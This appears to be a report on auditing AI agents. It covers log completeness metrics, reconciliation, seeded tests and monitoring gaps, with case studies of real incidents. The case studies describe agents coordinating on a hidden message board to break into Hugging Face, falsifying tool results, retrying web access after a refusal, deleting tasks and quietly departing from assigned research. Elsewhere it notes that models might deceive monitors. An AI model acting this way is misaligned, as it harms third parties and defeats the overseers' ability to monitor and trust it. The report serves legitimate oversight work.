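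### Whether automated reviewers restore coverage

The main reason to automate review is volume. At ten minutes each, people would need almost 16,700 hours to review the 100,000 transcripts that Anthropic's offline system flags in a week. The 50 that reach them would take a little over eight hours. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, helped investigate an incident in which many agents coordinated their actions. According to Inc. Russia, he thinks people couldn't have worked through the data without AI.

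Automated review can also become cheaper and better as models improve. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess the safety of each conversation immediately after it replied. This adds little computation because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to read a short instruction and write a short verdict. The method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That false-positive rate is acceptable for a first stage but far too high if people must review every alert, since a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 alerts.

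The main objection to automated review is that reviewers may share blind spots with the agents they review. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, write that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies, and that developers often build them from their own models. Two models with similar training may accept the same false explanation. If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad actions and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. If they miss the same actions, the second reviewer adds nothing, even though two systems checked every action.

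The 78% figure for self-assessment measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't account for harmful conversations that both missed. But Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods hadn't, so it doesn't share all their blind spots. However, Zhang and colleagues designed it to detect misuse by users, and a model may be a less reliable judge of its own misconduct.

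Reviewers that use different kinds of evidence seem to share fewer errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers. They tested jailbreaks, but the same approach makes sense for agents. Simon Willison, a technology blogger quoted by Inc. Russia, prefers detailed network logs and conventional analysis to AI monitors, partly because a model might try to deceive another model that it suspects of watching it. A rule can check a payment against the bank's record without relying on the agent's explanation.

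A reviewer that examines one session at a time will miss some problems. Arora lists slow, persistent attempts and coordination between agents among the behaviours that current monitors are likely to miss. If 100 agents each read 500 customer files, every session may look normal, even though the agents have read 50,000 files in total. To notice this, a firm needs running totals for each account, agent and kind of data, which conventional software can calculate more cheaply than a language model can.

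People who use these tools also report mixed results. In the Splunk survey that Infosecurity Magazine covered, 86% said AI had helped them detect IT or security problems faster, while 14% said agents had made problems harder to detect and resolve. One of the main reasons was the time they spent checking whether the agent was right.

The case for automated review is still stronger than the case against it at this scale, because without it nobody would examine most of the actions. But a firm shouldn't count an action as safe just because a model has examined it. People should regularly read a random sample of what the automated stages dismissed. Anthropic's offline system dismisses roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and reading 300 of them at ten minutes each would take 50 hours. Even if the reviewers found nothing wrong in the sample, up to about 1,000 of that week's dismissed transcripts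 could still be bad.

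## Testing whether the record is complete

Reviewers can examine only recorded actions, so a firm also needs to know how many are missing. Nian and colleagues define two measures of a record's completeness. The Action Coverage Rate (ACR) is the share of relevant actions that left any trace in the record. Record Fidelity (RF) is the average share of necessary fields that the record contains for the actions it covers.

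ACR = |*C*| / |*R*|

RF = (1 / |*C*|) × Σ |*F*(*s*) ∩ *G*(*s*)| / |*F*(*s*)|, summed over every action *s* in *C*

*R* is the set of actions that matter to the firm's policies, and *C* is the subset of *R* with at least one field in the record. For an action *s*, *F*(*s*) is the smallest set of fields that is enough to reconstruct the action's outside effect, and *G*(*s*) is the set of fields the record preserves. Vertical bars denote the number of items in a set, and ∩ denotes the items two sets share.

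Suppose the insurer's claims agent takes ten relevant actions during a task.

| Action | Taken | Recorded | Fields needed | Fields kept per recorded action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Database reads | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Payments | 2 | 0 | 5 | None |

The record includes eight of the ten actions, so the ACR is 80%. It keeps 80% of the fields for each of the four recorded emails and 50% for each of the four recorded reads, so the RF is (4 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.5) / 8, or 65%. Multiplying the ACR by the RF shows that the record holds an average of 52% of what an investigator would need across all ten actions.

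Either number can be misleading on its own. If the harness stopped logging database reads, the RF would rise from 65% to 80% because the worst entries would be gone. The ACR would fall to 40%. The ACR also gives a payment the same weight as a read. If the agent made another 90 reads and the harness logged them all, the ACR would reach 98% with both payments still missing. The insurer should therefore calculate both measures separately for each kind of action.

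Nian and colleagues did not measure the ACR or RF of any existing system. They compared published approaches and found none that covered all five of their conditions for an audit, and only two with any protection against tampering. They also describe their own tool, which intercepts tool calls and stores each call's name, arguments, output, time and policy decision. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, so keeping detailed records seems practical for calls that pass through such a tool. They do not say what ACR is good enough.

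Calculating the ACR also requires knowing how many relevant actions the agent took, including the unrecorded ones, and a working firm doesn't have that number.

### Why a log cannot prove its own completeness

Zhao proves that the agent's log can't supply this number. The proof relies on a few assumptions about who writes each record:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may sign it. It may leave actions out, but it never records an action that it did not take.
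- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party can't alter or forge those entries.
- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave that approval.

A "world" is one possible history of the period, including its records. A decision rule takes some of the records as input and classifies a claim as "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

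The claim in the earlier example was that every external email with an attachment in March had an approved grant. The agent's log would be the same whether the agent sent only three approved emails or also sent an unapproved fourth. The claim is true in the first case and false in the second, so a sound rule that reads only the log cannot return "supported" or "contradicted" and must return "undecidable".

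The same reasoning applies no matter how detailed the agent's log is. If someone could add a violation to every possible history without changing the independent records a rule reads, no sound rule can return "supported".

An auditor can't tell from the agent's log alone whether the risk of a wrong verdict is small, because a log that omits one email looks the same as a log that omits a hundred. Auditors routinely accept a small risk of error, so they might consider this standard too strict for rejecting a verdict that could be wrong in even one conceivable world. But to know that the risk is small, they have to estimate it from another source, such as a second record or test actions whose number they know.

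Refuting the claim that a grant covered every email the agent sent takes much less evidence than proving it. One recorded email is enough if a complete grant log contains no grant that covers it, even if other records are missing. The grant log must be complete because a grant that appears to be missing might have been in an hour of data that the server lost.

The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is the hardest to accept for real software. If a harness logs an email before sending it and crashes in between, the log will contain an entry for an email that was never sent. Such false entries matter for refutation whenever the agent's own entry is the only evidence that the agent, rather than a person using the same account, sent a particular email.

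### The fourth email

In Zhao's example, the gateway lists four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log lists only three, even though its signature verifies. A person may have used the account to send the fourth email, the agent may have sent it by a route that its log doesn't cover, or the log may have dropped the entry. The authorization server holds no grant for the email, but the verdict is "undecidable" rather than a violation, because the claim concerns only emails that the agent sent and nobody has established who sent this one.

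The gateway's identifier for the program that submitted the message could settle the matter, but the gateway in this case did not log it. If the program was the agent's harness and the grant log is complete, the email refutes the claim. If it was an employee's desktop mail program, the email falls outside the claim. The log's coverage for this kind of email is 75% if the agent sent all four, and 100% if a person sent the fourth.

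Even if nobody had found an unapproved email, the claim about March would lack support until someone had matched every delivery in the gateway's log to a grant.

### What signatures and hash chains protect

Most technical protections for logs address integrity (whether entries have been changed) rather than completeness (whether every agent action was recorded). In a hash chain, each entry includes a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain at that point. A signature shows that the holder of a particular key vouched for the entries. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels (none, append-only, hash-chained and signed), but even a log at the top level can omit many of the agent's actions.

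Whoever controls the log and its signing key can alter an old entry and rebuild the hash chain from there. To detect this, the auditor needs a checkpoint, a copy of the chain's latest hash kept by another party. A checkpoint can show whether earlier entries have changed since it was made, but not whether the log was complete and correct at that time. Similarly, signing an old log can't show that nobody changed it before the signing.

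Some designs try to make the record complete by changing who or what does the recording. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) rejects policies that merely instruct an agent to log itself, because a bug or a compromised operator could skip an entry. The paper proposes K-Veritas, a system that uses a recording hook (code that runs automatically with each designated action), and claims completeness "by construction". That claim is reasonable for actions that can happen only through the hook, but a script started by a shell call can act without going through it.

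*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's action sign a receipt for it. Nobody can forge such a receipt, but an owner who queries the receipt log for everything the agent did can't tell whether the log's operator has left some receipts out. The owner can download the whole log and search it locally, or have services send each receipt to several independent logs, whose operators would all have to cooperate to hide it.

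### The *Hearsay* experiment

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the difference between integrity and completeness on aider, an open-source coding harness. They ran aider on 14 programming tasks, added a hash chain to its record, and modified aider to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, it left the model's first reply out of the record. In another 14, it made up a closing statement from the model that every test had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs.

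The researchers also kept a ledger outside the harness that logged every message between the harness and the model, every program that started and every file that changed. One check looked for messages in the ledger that were missing from the record, and another looked for text in the record that had no source in the ledger. Together they found all 14 omissions and all 14 fabrications. Neither check reported anything on 28 unmodified aider records from the same tasks.

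The hash chain's score of zero was predictable, because it protects whatever the harness writes, true or false. The result demonstrates Zhao's argument on real software more than it measures a failure rate. The ledger's perfect score came from an easy test. The researchers knew what was false and repeated only two kinds of falsehood, and aider's records in these runs were short.

In a later, harder test, Dai and colleagues fixed all the comparison rules, then altered copies of records from three harnesses running a different company's model. The checks found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms about added or changed text in 84 unaltered records. In an earlier set of records from five harnesses, the checks found 109 of 115 alterations. They also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records when the researchers exempted only the harmless differences they had named in advance. After the researchers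 read the records and added exemptions, the checks flagged one. A firm comparing its logs for the first time should probably expect a false-alarm rate closer to 37 in 115.

The comparison also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. In 28 runs of SWE-agent, another coding harness, the model sent 412 tool calls, and 37 of them were missing from the saved records. The harness had rejected 35 of these, 21 because the model sent several calls at once and 14 because they contained an argument the harness didn't accept. It saved neither the calls nor the rejections.

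These figures give an ACR of 91% (375/412), one of the few measured for an existing harness. If refused calls don't count as relevant actions, the ACR rises to 99.5% (375/377). For the insurer, 91% is the better figure because its minimum record is supposed to include blocked attempts.

Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether a record is faithful. Dai and colleagues asked two AI models to judge individual aider records. Of the 14 records that omitted a reply, one model called 7 unfaithful and the other called 8. The models also misjudged faithful records, with one calling 5 of 13 unfaithful and the other 11 of 14. In a separate test with altered copies of records, a panel of human readers noticed 37% of the alterations.

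The outside ledger also has limits. The check for omissions compares messages, so it would miss a script's change to a file if no message mentioned it. In another test, the harness wrote a false test result in its record and gave the model the same result, so the false result also appeared in the ledger's messages. In all 11 such runs, the ledger still exposed it through the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. A model given the comparison rules found one gap in them, which a one-line repair closed in a second round of attempts.

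The firm that operates the ledger could also rewrite it, so Dai and colleagues compared the messages from the 84 runs with the model provider's own stored copies. All 708 calls matched exactly. For two harnesses tested later, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls. All the runs were coding tasks that took at most seven minutes, so the results may not carry over to an agent that works in a mailbox for days.

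Few firms are likely to have such a ledger already. Dai and colleagues used an AI model to review sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. A model from a second company gave the same result for fifteen of the sixteen.

### Reconciling two records

The insurer can apply the same idea to its existing logs. Reconciliation matches two records of the same actions in both directions to find entries that only one of them holds. For the emails that the claims agent sent in March, the insurer could proceed as follows:

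1. Define the accounts, the period and what counts as one action. An email to three people may produce one entry in the agent's log and three at the gateway.
2. Get the gateway's log from the team that runs the gateway, in full, and filter it afterwards. Note any hours when the gateway's logging was down.
3. Convert times, addresses and identifiers to the same format.
4. Match entries one to one, using the correlation identifier where both logs have it. For the rest, use the recipient, the file hash and a time window of perhaps a minute.
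5. List the entries left over on each side.
6. Look for evidence that explains each one, and mark the rest as unresolved.

Each log entry should match only one delivery, because an agent may send the same email twice. If one entry can match both deliveries, the duplicate goes unnoticed.

| Entry found only in | Harmless explanations | Serious explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway's log | A person used the account; the agent sent the email just before the period began | The harness dropped the entry; the agent used an unlogged route |
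| Agent's log | A rule blocked the email; the gateway delivered it after the period ended | The harness recorded an email that never left; the gateway's log has a gap |

Financial auditors test separately whether a record is complete and whether the events in it happened. Tracing entries from the email gateway to the agent's log tests completeness, while tracing them from the log to the gateway tests what auditors call occurrence. Zhao takes this distinction from ISA 315, an international auditing standard. A firm that traces in only one direction will miss either unrecorded emails or invented ones.

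People will soon want to exempt the harmless entries left over from each comparison, to avoid explaining the same forty every month. The insurer should write down each exemption before the next comparison and count how many entries it removes. Exemptions should depend on an entry's type or position, as Dai and colleagues' did, not its wording. A rule that ignores every email with "test" in the subject line would also ignore real emails that happen to use the word there.

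A comparison that finds no differences may be too loose to detect them. To rule this out, Dai and colleagues compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different task, and the check flagged every one. The insurer could compare the agent's log for March with the gateway's log for April. Almost no entries should match, and if many do, the time window or the matching fields need tightening.

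### Estimating what both records missed

Reconciliation compares the agent's log with the logs of the outside services it acted on, to find actions recorded on only one side. If the agent's log holds 900 actions on those services, the services' logs hold 800, and 750 entries match, then 150 actions appear only in the agent's log and 50 appear only in the services' logs.

| | In the services' logs | Not in the services' logs | Total |
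|---|---|---|---|
| In the agent's log | 750 | 150 | 900 |
| Not in the agent's log | 50 | Unknown | |
| Total | 800 | | |

The two logs contain 950 different actions between them. To estimate the unknown cell, the insurer can use capture-recapture, a method from wildlife biology that follows the same reasoning as the earlier estimate of undiscovered agents. The agent's log holds 750 of the services' 800 actions, or 93.75%. If it also holds 93.75% of all actions, the total is 900 / 0.9375, or 960. In general:

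Estimated total = (entries in log 1 × entries in log 2) / matches

About ten actions would then be missing from both logs. Chance alone could put this estimate off by roughly seven in either direction, so the data would be consistent with any number from three to seventeen.

The larger uncertainty comes from the assumptions. Both logs must cover the same kinds of action over the same period, and the matching must be correct. If the insurer missed 30 matches, it would count only 720 and estimate a total of 1,000 actions. It would also wrongly count 980 different actions across the two logs, so its estimate of actions missing from both would double to 20.

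The method also assumes that the two logs fail independently. As with the searches for agents, the estimate is too low if both tend to miss the same actions. Suppose the 900 and 800 entries come from two channels:

| Channel | Agent's log | Services' logs | Matches | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 700 | 700 | 690 | 710 |
| Scripts | 200 | 100 | 60 | 333 |

The entries and matches add up to the same totals as before, but the estimates now add up to about 1,043 actions. That means roughly 93 actions are in neither log, instead of ten, and almost all of them are by scripts. The insurer should therefore make a separate estimate for each channel and treat the result as a minimum unless it has a good reason to think the logs fail independently. For example, two logs that depend on the same logging library would lose the same actions whenever that library failed, so the logs would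 match perfectly and the estimate of missing actions would be zero.

### Seeding known actions

The insurer can avoid estimating the number of actions by creating some itself. In a seeded test, staff have the agents carry out harmless, easily recognised actions, then check whether each one reached the log. They might have the claims agent send numbered emails to an outside mailbox the insurer owns. The mailbox shows which emails went out, so staff won't mistake an email that failed to send for a missing log entry.

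If the log missed 0.1% of such actions, the chance that it would record all 3,000 would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. If it does record all 3,000, the insurer can therefore be 95% confident that it misses less than about 0.1% of actions like these.

| Seeded actions, none missed | Upper limit on the missed share, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If the log misses one of the 3,000, the limit rises to about 0.16%. Even with a limit of 0.1%, up to 200 of the insurer's 200,000 daily actions could go unrecorded.

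The result applies only to actions like those in the test. If the insurer divides its 3,000 actions equally among email, database updates and payments, the limit for each channel is about 0.3%. The kind of call tested also matters. In Dai and colleagues' runs, 9% of SWE-agent's calls were missing from its record. Its known gaps came mostly from calls it refused, so a test of 3,000 ordinary calls sent one at a time might well have found none missing.

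A good set of test actions therefore includes awkward cases, such as several calls at once, blocked calls, very long arguments, work by sub-agents and tasks that crash partway through. The calculation treats each email as a separate trial, but three thousand emails sent on one quiet afternoon are strong evidence only about that afternoon. If logging fails only when the network is busy or after a software update, the insurer will notice only if it spreads the test actions over several weeks. The team that runs the log shouldn't know which actions are tests, but someone in security should, in case a test sets off an alert.

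Testers can also use seeded actions to measure Record Fidelity (RF), because they know what each entry should contain. The RF formula counts whether a field survived, so an entry with the wrong recipient would score as well as an accurate one. But a tester who chose the recipient would see the mistake.

### Actions that bypass every record

None of these methods can detect an action that bypasses every recorded path. Suppose an employee connects an unregistered agent on a home computer to a supplier's website, where it places orders in the insurer's name. The insurer's logs contain no trace of the orders, and the supplier doesn't share its own logs, so reconciliation finds no unmatched entry. Capture-recapture assumes that every action had some chance of appearing in each log, and these orders had none. Seeded tests cover only the channels the tester knows about. Zhao therefore lists the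 absence of such a bypass as something an operator still can't guarantee, even if it reconciles its logs in both directions.

The insurer can limit the paths available to agents on its own systems. Dai and colleagues ran each of their 84 later tests in an isolated network whose only exit was the proxy that kept the ledger, and no outside connection succeeded in any run. The claim that the ledger is complete then depends mainly on the isolation, which staff can test by trying a forbidden connection and confirming that it fails.

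The insurer can also compare totals when actions change something it can count. If a bank account's opening balance and its logged payments and receipts don't add up to its closing balance, at least one transaction is missing from the log. This check can work even if nobody knows which agent, account or website was involved. But it misses errors that cancel out. It also misses actions that only read data, such as copying a customer's file through an unrecorded path, because they leave every balance unchanged.

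## How gaps arise and how they are discovered

In most of the cases that AI developers and outside researchers have published, the gap came to light without tests like these. Something else, such as slow progress on a project or an incident at another company, drew attention to the missing records. Because the cases come from a handful of organisations and exclude gaps that nobody has noticed, they are a poor guide to how common gaps are, but they show fairly clearly how gaps arise.

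### Anthropic's contractor platforms

Contractors at outside vendors talk to Claude and rate its answers on Anthropic's human feedback platforms. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon gave no protection on these platforms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, based on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, that about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges in that time. This gap was in monitoring how people used a model, but the same fault could also hide an agent's actions.

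The cause was a single flag, meant only for internal use, that turned off both blocking and logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". A blog post on the Risk Report, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, gives the same explanation. Both accounts also say that the classifiers didn't run at all, which is hard to reconcile with the mention of flagged traffic. Perhaps the classifiers ran and the system discarded their results. Either way, reviewers received no alerts from these platforms for eleven months.

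Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February 2026, did not consider the platforms a source of risk, so the people who prepared it had little reason to check the classifiers there. The Next Web doesn't explain what led Anthropic to find the gap in April. That month, an outside tip exposed a separate problem: a few contractors on the same platforms had obtained an API key and were using models outside their assigned work. The access had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it.

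Although the alerts were missing, Anthropic had kept the conversations. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people sent during the period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming (exercises in which people try to make a model misbehave) and 62 from neither. Staff read all 62, plus a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could be used for harmless or harmful ends.

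This is fairly good evidence that nothing terrible happened, but it depends heavily on Sonnet 5. The model read only the human side of each conversation, and The Next Web mentions no check of the transcripts Sonnet 5 passed over. The red-teaming transcripts also deserved more attention because, as Anthropic concedes, an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. Even if all 30 transcripts in the sample were harmless, up to about a tenth of the 378 could still be harmful. Anthropic thinks the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems exist elsewhere.

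### Anthropic's own agents

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* also describes an agent that deleted a large number of tasks. According to the report, the agent was outside the scope of offline monitoring and left too few logs for Anthropic to establish why it had acted. Investigators knew what kind of action had occurred but couldn't tell, for example, whether the agent had misread an instruction or ignored one. The blog post doesn't say how long such agents had gone unmonitored or who noticed the deletions.

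The agent's case combines two faults that need separate fixes. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic later extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its agents, but this monitoring can't cover actions that aren't logged.

In another case, a record existed, but no one had read it. Several Claude agents doing safety research shared a notebook, while the researchers followed their progress through automated scores and summaries. One agent had concerns about the task and wrote in the notebook that it would refine existing techniques instead of looking for new ones. Later agents did the same. The scores still looked normal. After three days, someone wondered why progress was slow, opened the notebook and found the explanation. Without those notes, the researchers would have had much more trouble finding the cause.

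A search for past incidents can also have gaps. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic says it used an AI agent to find these transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. The agent missed a set of transcripts from other evaluations with internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident from January. Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could examine the incident seven months after it happened. It then widened its search to the 481 million transcripts mentioned earlier.

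Handing records to an outsider seems to have worked as a completeness test here, although nobody planned it as one. It required someone to list the existing records, and the list didn't match what Anthropic had scanned.

### Microsoft Copilot Studio

Firms use Microsoft Copilot Studio to build their own agents. Microsoft states that its audit log records administrative activities for Copilot Studio by default for every customer. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports four kinds of change that left no entry:

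- Changes to how users sign in to an agent
- Changes to the setting that sends an agent's activity, including its conversations, to a separate logging service
- Sharing an agent with other people
- Publishing a new version of an agent

Datadog's researchers identified the gap on 29 August 2025, and Microsoft had repaired it by 5 October. Datadog's post doesn't give a cause or establish when the gap began.

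The researchers were studying a different security problem when they noticed that some changes to an agent's settings didn't appear in the log. They created a new agent, made several changes that should have produced entries, and compared the log with Microsoft's documentation. After 30 minutes, it contained only two kinds of Copilot Studio entry, neither of them among the four. They waited 24 hours, but no more entries appeared. The test was small, and any customer with a spare account could have run it.

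Microsoft reproduced the fault within two weeks of Datadog's report and rated it "Important". In mid-October, Datadog confirmed that all four kinds of entry were appearing. Microsoft said a fifth event on Datadog's list was logged as intended, and updated its documentation. But in November, two of the four kinds were missing again. Microsoft planned another fix for January. After that, Datadog saw one kind only some of the time. In March 2026, Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce the remaining problem.

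A single test can easily miss an intermittent fault like this, so customers should repeat such tests, particularly after the vendor announces a repair. Datadog sells products that detect changes to agents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but its original finding is solid because Microsoft reproduced it. Only Datadog's testing supports the later finding.

A customer can still use sign-in logs and general activity logs to find out who used Copilot Studio during the gap, but not who changed which setting. The missing entry for conversation logging is the most worrying, because if someone turned that logging off, conversations would stop appearing and there would be no administrative entry recording the change. Datadog describes what an attacker could have done but doesn't report that anyone did it.

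### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

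The board was inside Artifactory, an internal store from which the agents fetched software packages. Many agents used the same credential for the store, so the credential alone didn't show which agent had posted a message. But the store kept the messages, and OpenAI had transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, so the main gap was in monitoring.

Before the incident, OpenAI used models to read its agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct. According to its technical report, this monitoring focused on employees' use of coding agents, not on research workloads such as training runs and evaluations. OpenAI also says that the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for, and Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover the effectiveness of its safeguards.

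Other systems did raise alarms, and some employees knew about the board weeks before the attack. The dates below come from OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posted the first message | Other agents found such notes the next day |
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the board, and disallowed internet access | The report describes no escalation |
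| 27 June | A security tool flagged network scanning | Responders found the board; on-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed a failure of the package store | Responders found that the store was compromised and rebuilt it; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer |
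| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual identity-related requests | Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside | The two companies compared their findings |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this history as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI partly agrees, saying that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or what the communication between agents meant. Responders had found the board more than a week earlier.

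About ten weeks passed between the first message and the day OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion. The comparison on 20 July worked like a reconciliation. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and its own investigation had turned up an OpenAI server name and the same outside storage account. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events, but when it disclosed the intrusion it didn't know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but hadn't recognised the victim.

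Much of the activity could still be reconstructed. Wijk and colleagues worked with the contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts. To estimate how much was missing, they took 100 random messages and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. With a sample of 100, that figure could be off by about six percentage points either way.

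Container resets seem to account for part of the missing activity. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had falsified, although the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. The transcripts didn't record when individual actions happened, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They would not have needed estimates if the agents' logs had stored the time of each call, as the minimum record does.

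### The Medicare portal and the UK test

The OpenAI agent mentioned earlier accessed the Australian Medicare portal through its web connection on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. It isn't clear why nobody noticed sooner. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident doesn't mention the portal, so it is also unclear whether the focus on coding agents explains the delay.

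It is also unclear how OpenAI discovered the access. Enough records survived to establish the agent's task and its second attempt after a refusal. OpenAI took between six and eleven weeks to learn of the access, then another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. Better monitoring can shorten only the first delay, since the second depends on how quickly someone decides to report the access.

The UK AI Security Institute responded much faster, containing its agent within an hour of the alert about outbound traffic. The security blog ai.rud.is (2026) reports that the institute ran one challenge 122 times between 25 and 28 July, and that agents acted against real internet targets in ten of those runs. The blog counts 19 distinct actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute could evidently still identify the actions and which models took them, and there is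 no sign of a serious gap in its records.

The institute's hour starts at the alarm, not at the agent's first action, so it doesn't measure how long the activity went unnoticed. Still, outbound network traffic was a good thing to monitor, because doing so doesn't require understanding the agent's task or trusting its harness. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 19 July also came from security tools that monitored infrastructure, not from reading the agents' reasoning. Much of the difference between the two organisations was in what people did after the first alert.

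### What the cases have in common

| Case | Channel | What was missing | How long | What revealed it | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor platforms | People's chats with Claude | Blocking and alerts | 11 months | Not reported | The conversations |
| Deleted tasks | An internal agent's actions | Offline monitoring and sufficient logs | Not reported | Not reported | The fact of the deletions, not the reason |
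| Shared notebook | Research agents' notes | Anyone reading them | 3 days | Slow progress | The notes |
| Missed transcripts | Internet access in evaluations | A set of transcripts in the first search | 7 months | Preparing records for METR | The transcripts |
| Copilot Studio | Changes to agents' settings | Four kinds of audit entry | At least 5 weeks, then intermittently | Outside researchers' test | Sign-ins and general activity |
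| Hugging Face | Message board in a package store | Monitoring of research agents' reasoning | 10 weeks | A security alert, then Hugging Face's findings | Over 90% of board activity in the main week |
| Medicare portal | Web access | Prompt detection | 6 to 11 weeks | Not reported | The agent's task and attempts |
| UK test | Internet connection | No known gap | Contained within an hour of the alarm | Unusual outbound traffic | 19 actions and the models responsible |

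*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* concludes from Anthropic's failures that detection systems set up in advance almost never detected a problem first. The wider set of cases mostly fits this pattern, but selection exaggerates it, because when a monitor catches a fault within minutes, the firm repairs it and rarely publishes anything.

Most of the cases also left more evidence than the monitoring gap would suggest. Firms that had kept the underlying conversations or transcripts could apply a new monitor to them later. But if an entry had never been written, as with the deleted tasks and the settings in Copilot Studio, no later review could replace it. A firm that can't maintain both full records and full monitoring on a channel should therefore usually secure the records first, unless the agent could do serious harm before anyone reads them.

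### Scope that follows a list of products

Firms tend to decide what to monitor by listing their products and internal tools. When someone then uses the same model in a training run or on a vendor's platform, that use isn't on the list. This happened with OpenAI's research agents and Anthropic's contractor platforms, and probably with the agent that deleted tasks.

A safer rule is to monitor any software that can send requests to the model, unless a named person has recorded an exemption with a reason and an expiry date. The firm can check each day that the rule is being followed by comparing the sessions its model servers handled with the sessions the monitor received. If the servers handled 50,000 sessions and the monitor received 46,000, someone has to account for the other 4,000.

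The insurer doesn't run its own model servers, but it can get the first number from its proxy or its provider's usage report. Like any record of model calls, these sources leave out what scripts do, and they also miss agents inside purchased software.

### Switches that control too much

Anthropic's flag had a legitimate use, because people who test a model's dangerous abilities sometimes need to turn blocking off. But the same flag also stopped the alerts, which was a mistake. There may have been a practical reason to stop them, since reviewers would have seen mostly expected alerts. About 95% of the 1,197 transcripts that the later review identified came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming.

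It would be better to keep the alerts, label the sessions as authorised tests and send them to a separate queue, where someone reads a sample. The label shouldn't exempt a session from review altogether, since a red-teamer could be an attacker.

Blocking and logging therefore need separate switches, and turning off either one should create an entry in a log that neither switch controls. If the insurer's developers turn off the block on emails to unfamiliar addresses for an afternoon of testing, the mail gateway should still log every email. The entry for the change should include who made it and when it expires, because otherwise the block may stay off for months after the test.

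### Failures that make no noise

A monitor that has stopped working looks the same as one with nothing to report, because neither produces alerts. The usual remedy is a heartbeat, a signal that a component sends at fixed intervals, perhaps once a minute. If the signal stops, a separate system raises an alarm, because an alarm sent through the broken component wouldn't arrive.

A heartbeat check would catch a crashed log server, but it would probably have missed the faults at Anthropic and Microsoft. Anthropic's classifiers could have been working normally on other traffic, and Microsoft's audit log was still receiving other entries. To catch such faults, the firm needs counts for each channel and each kind of event. On the contractor platforms, a daily count of zero recorded verdicts against about 400,000 exchanges would have exposed the fault on the first day.

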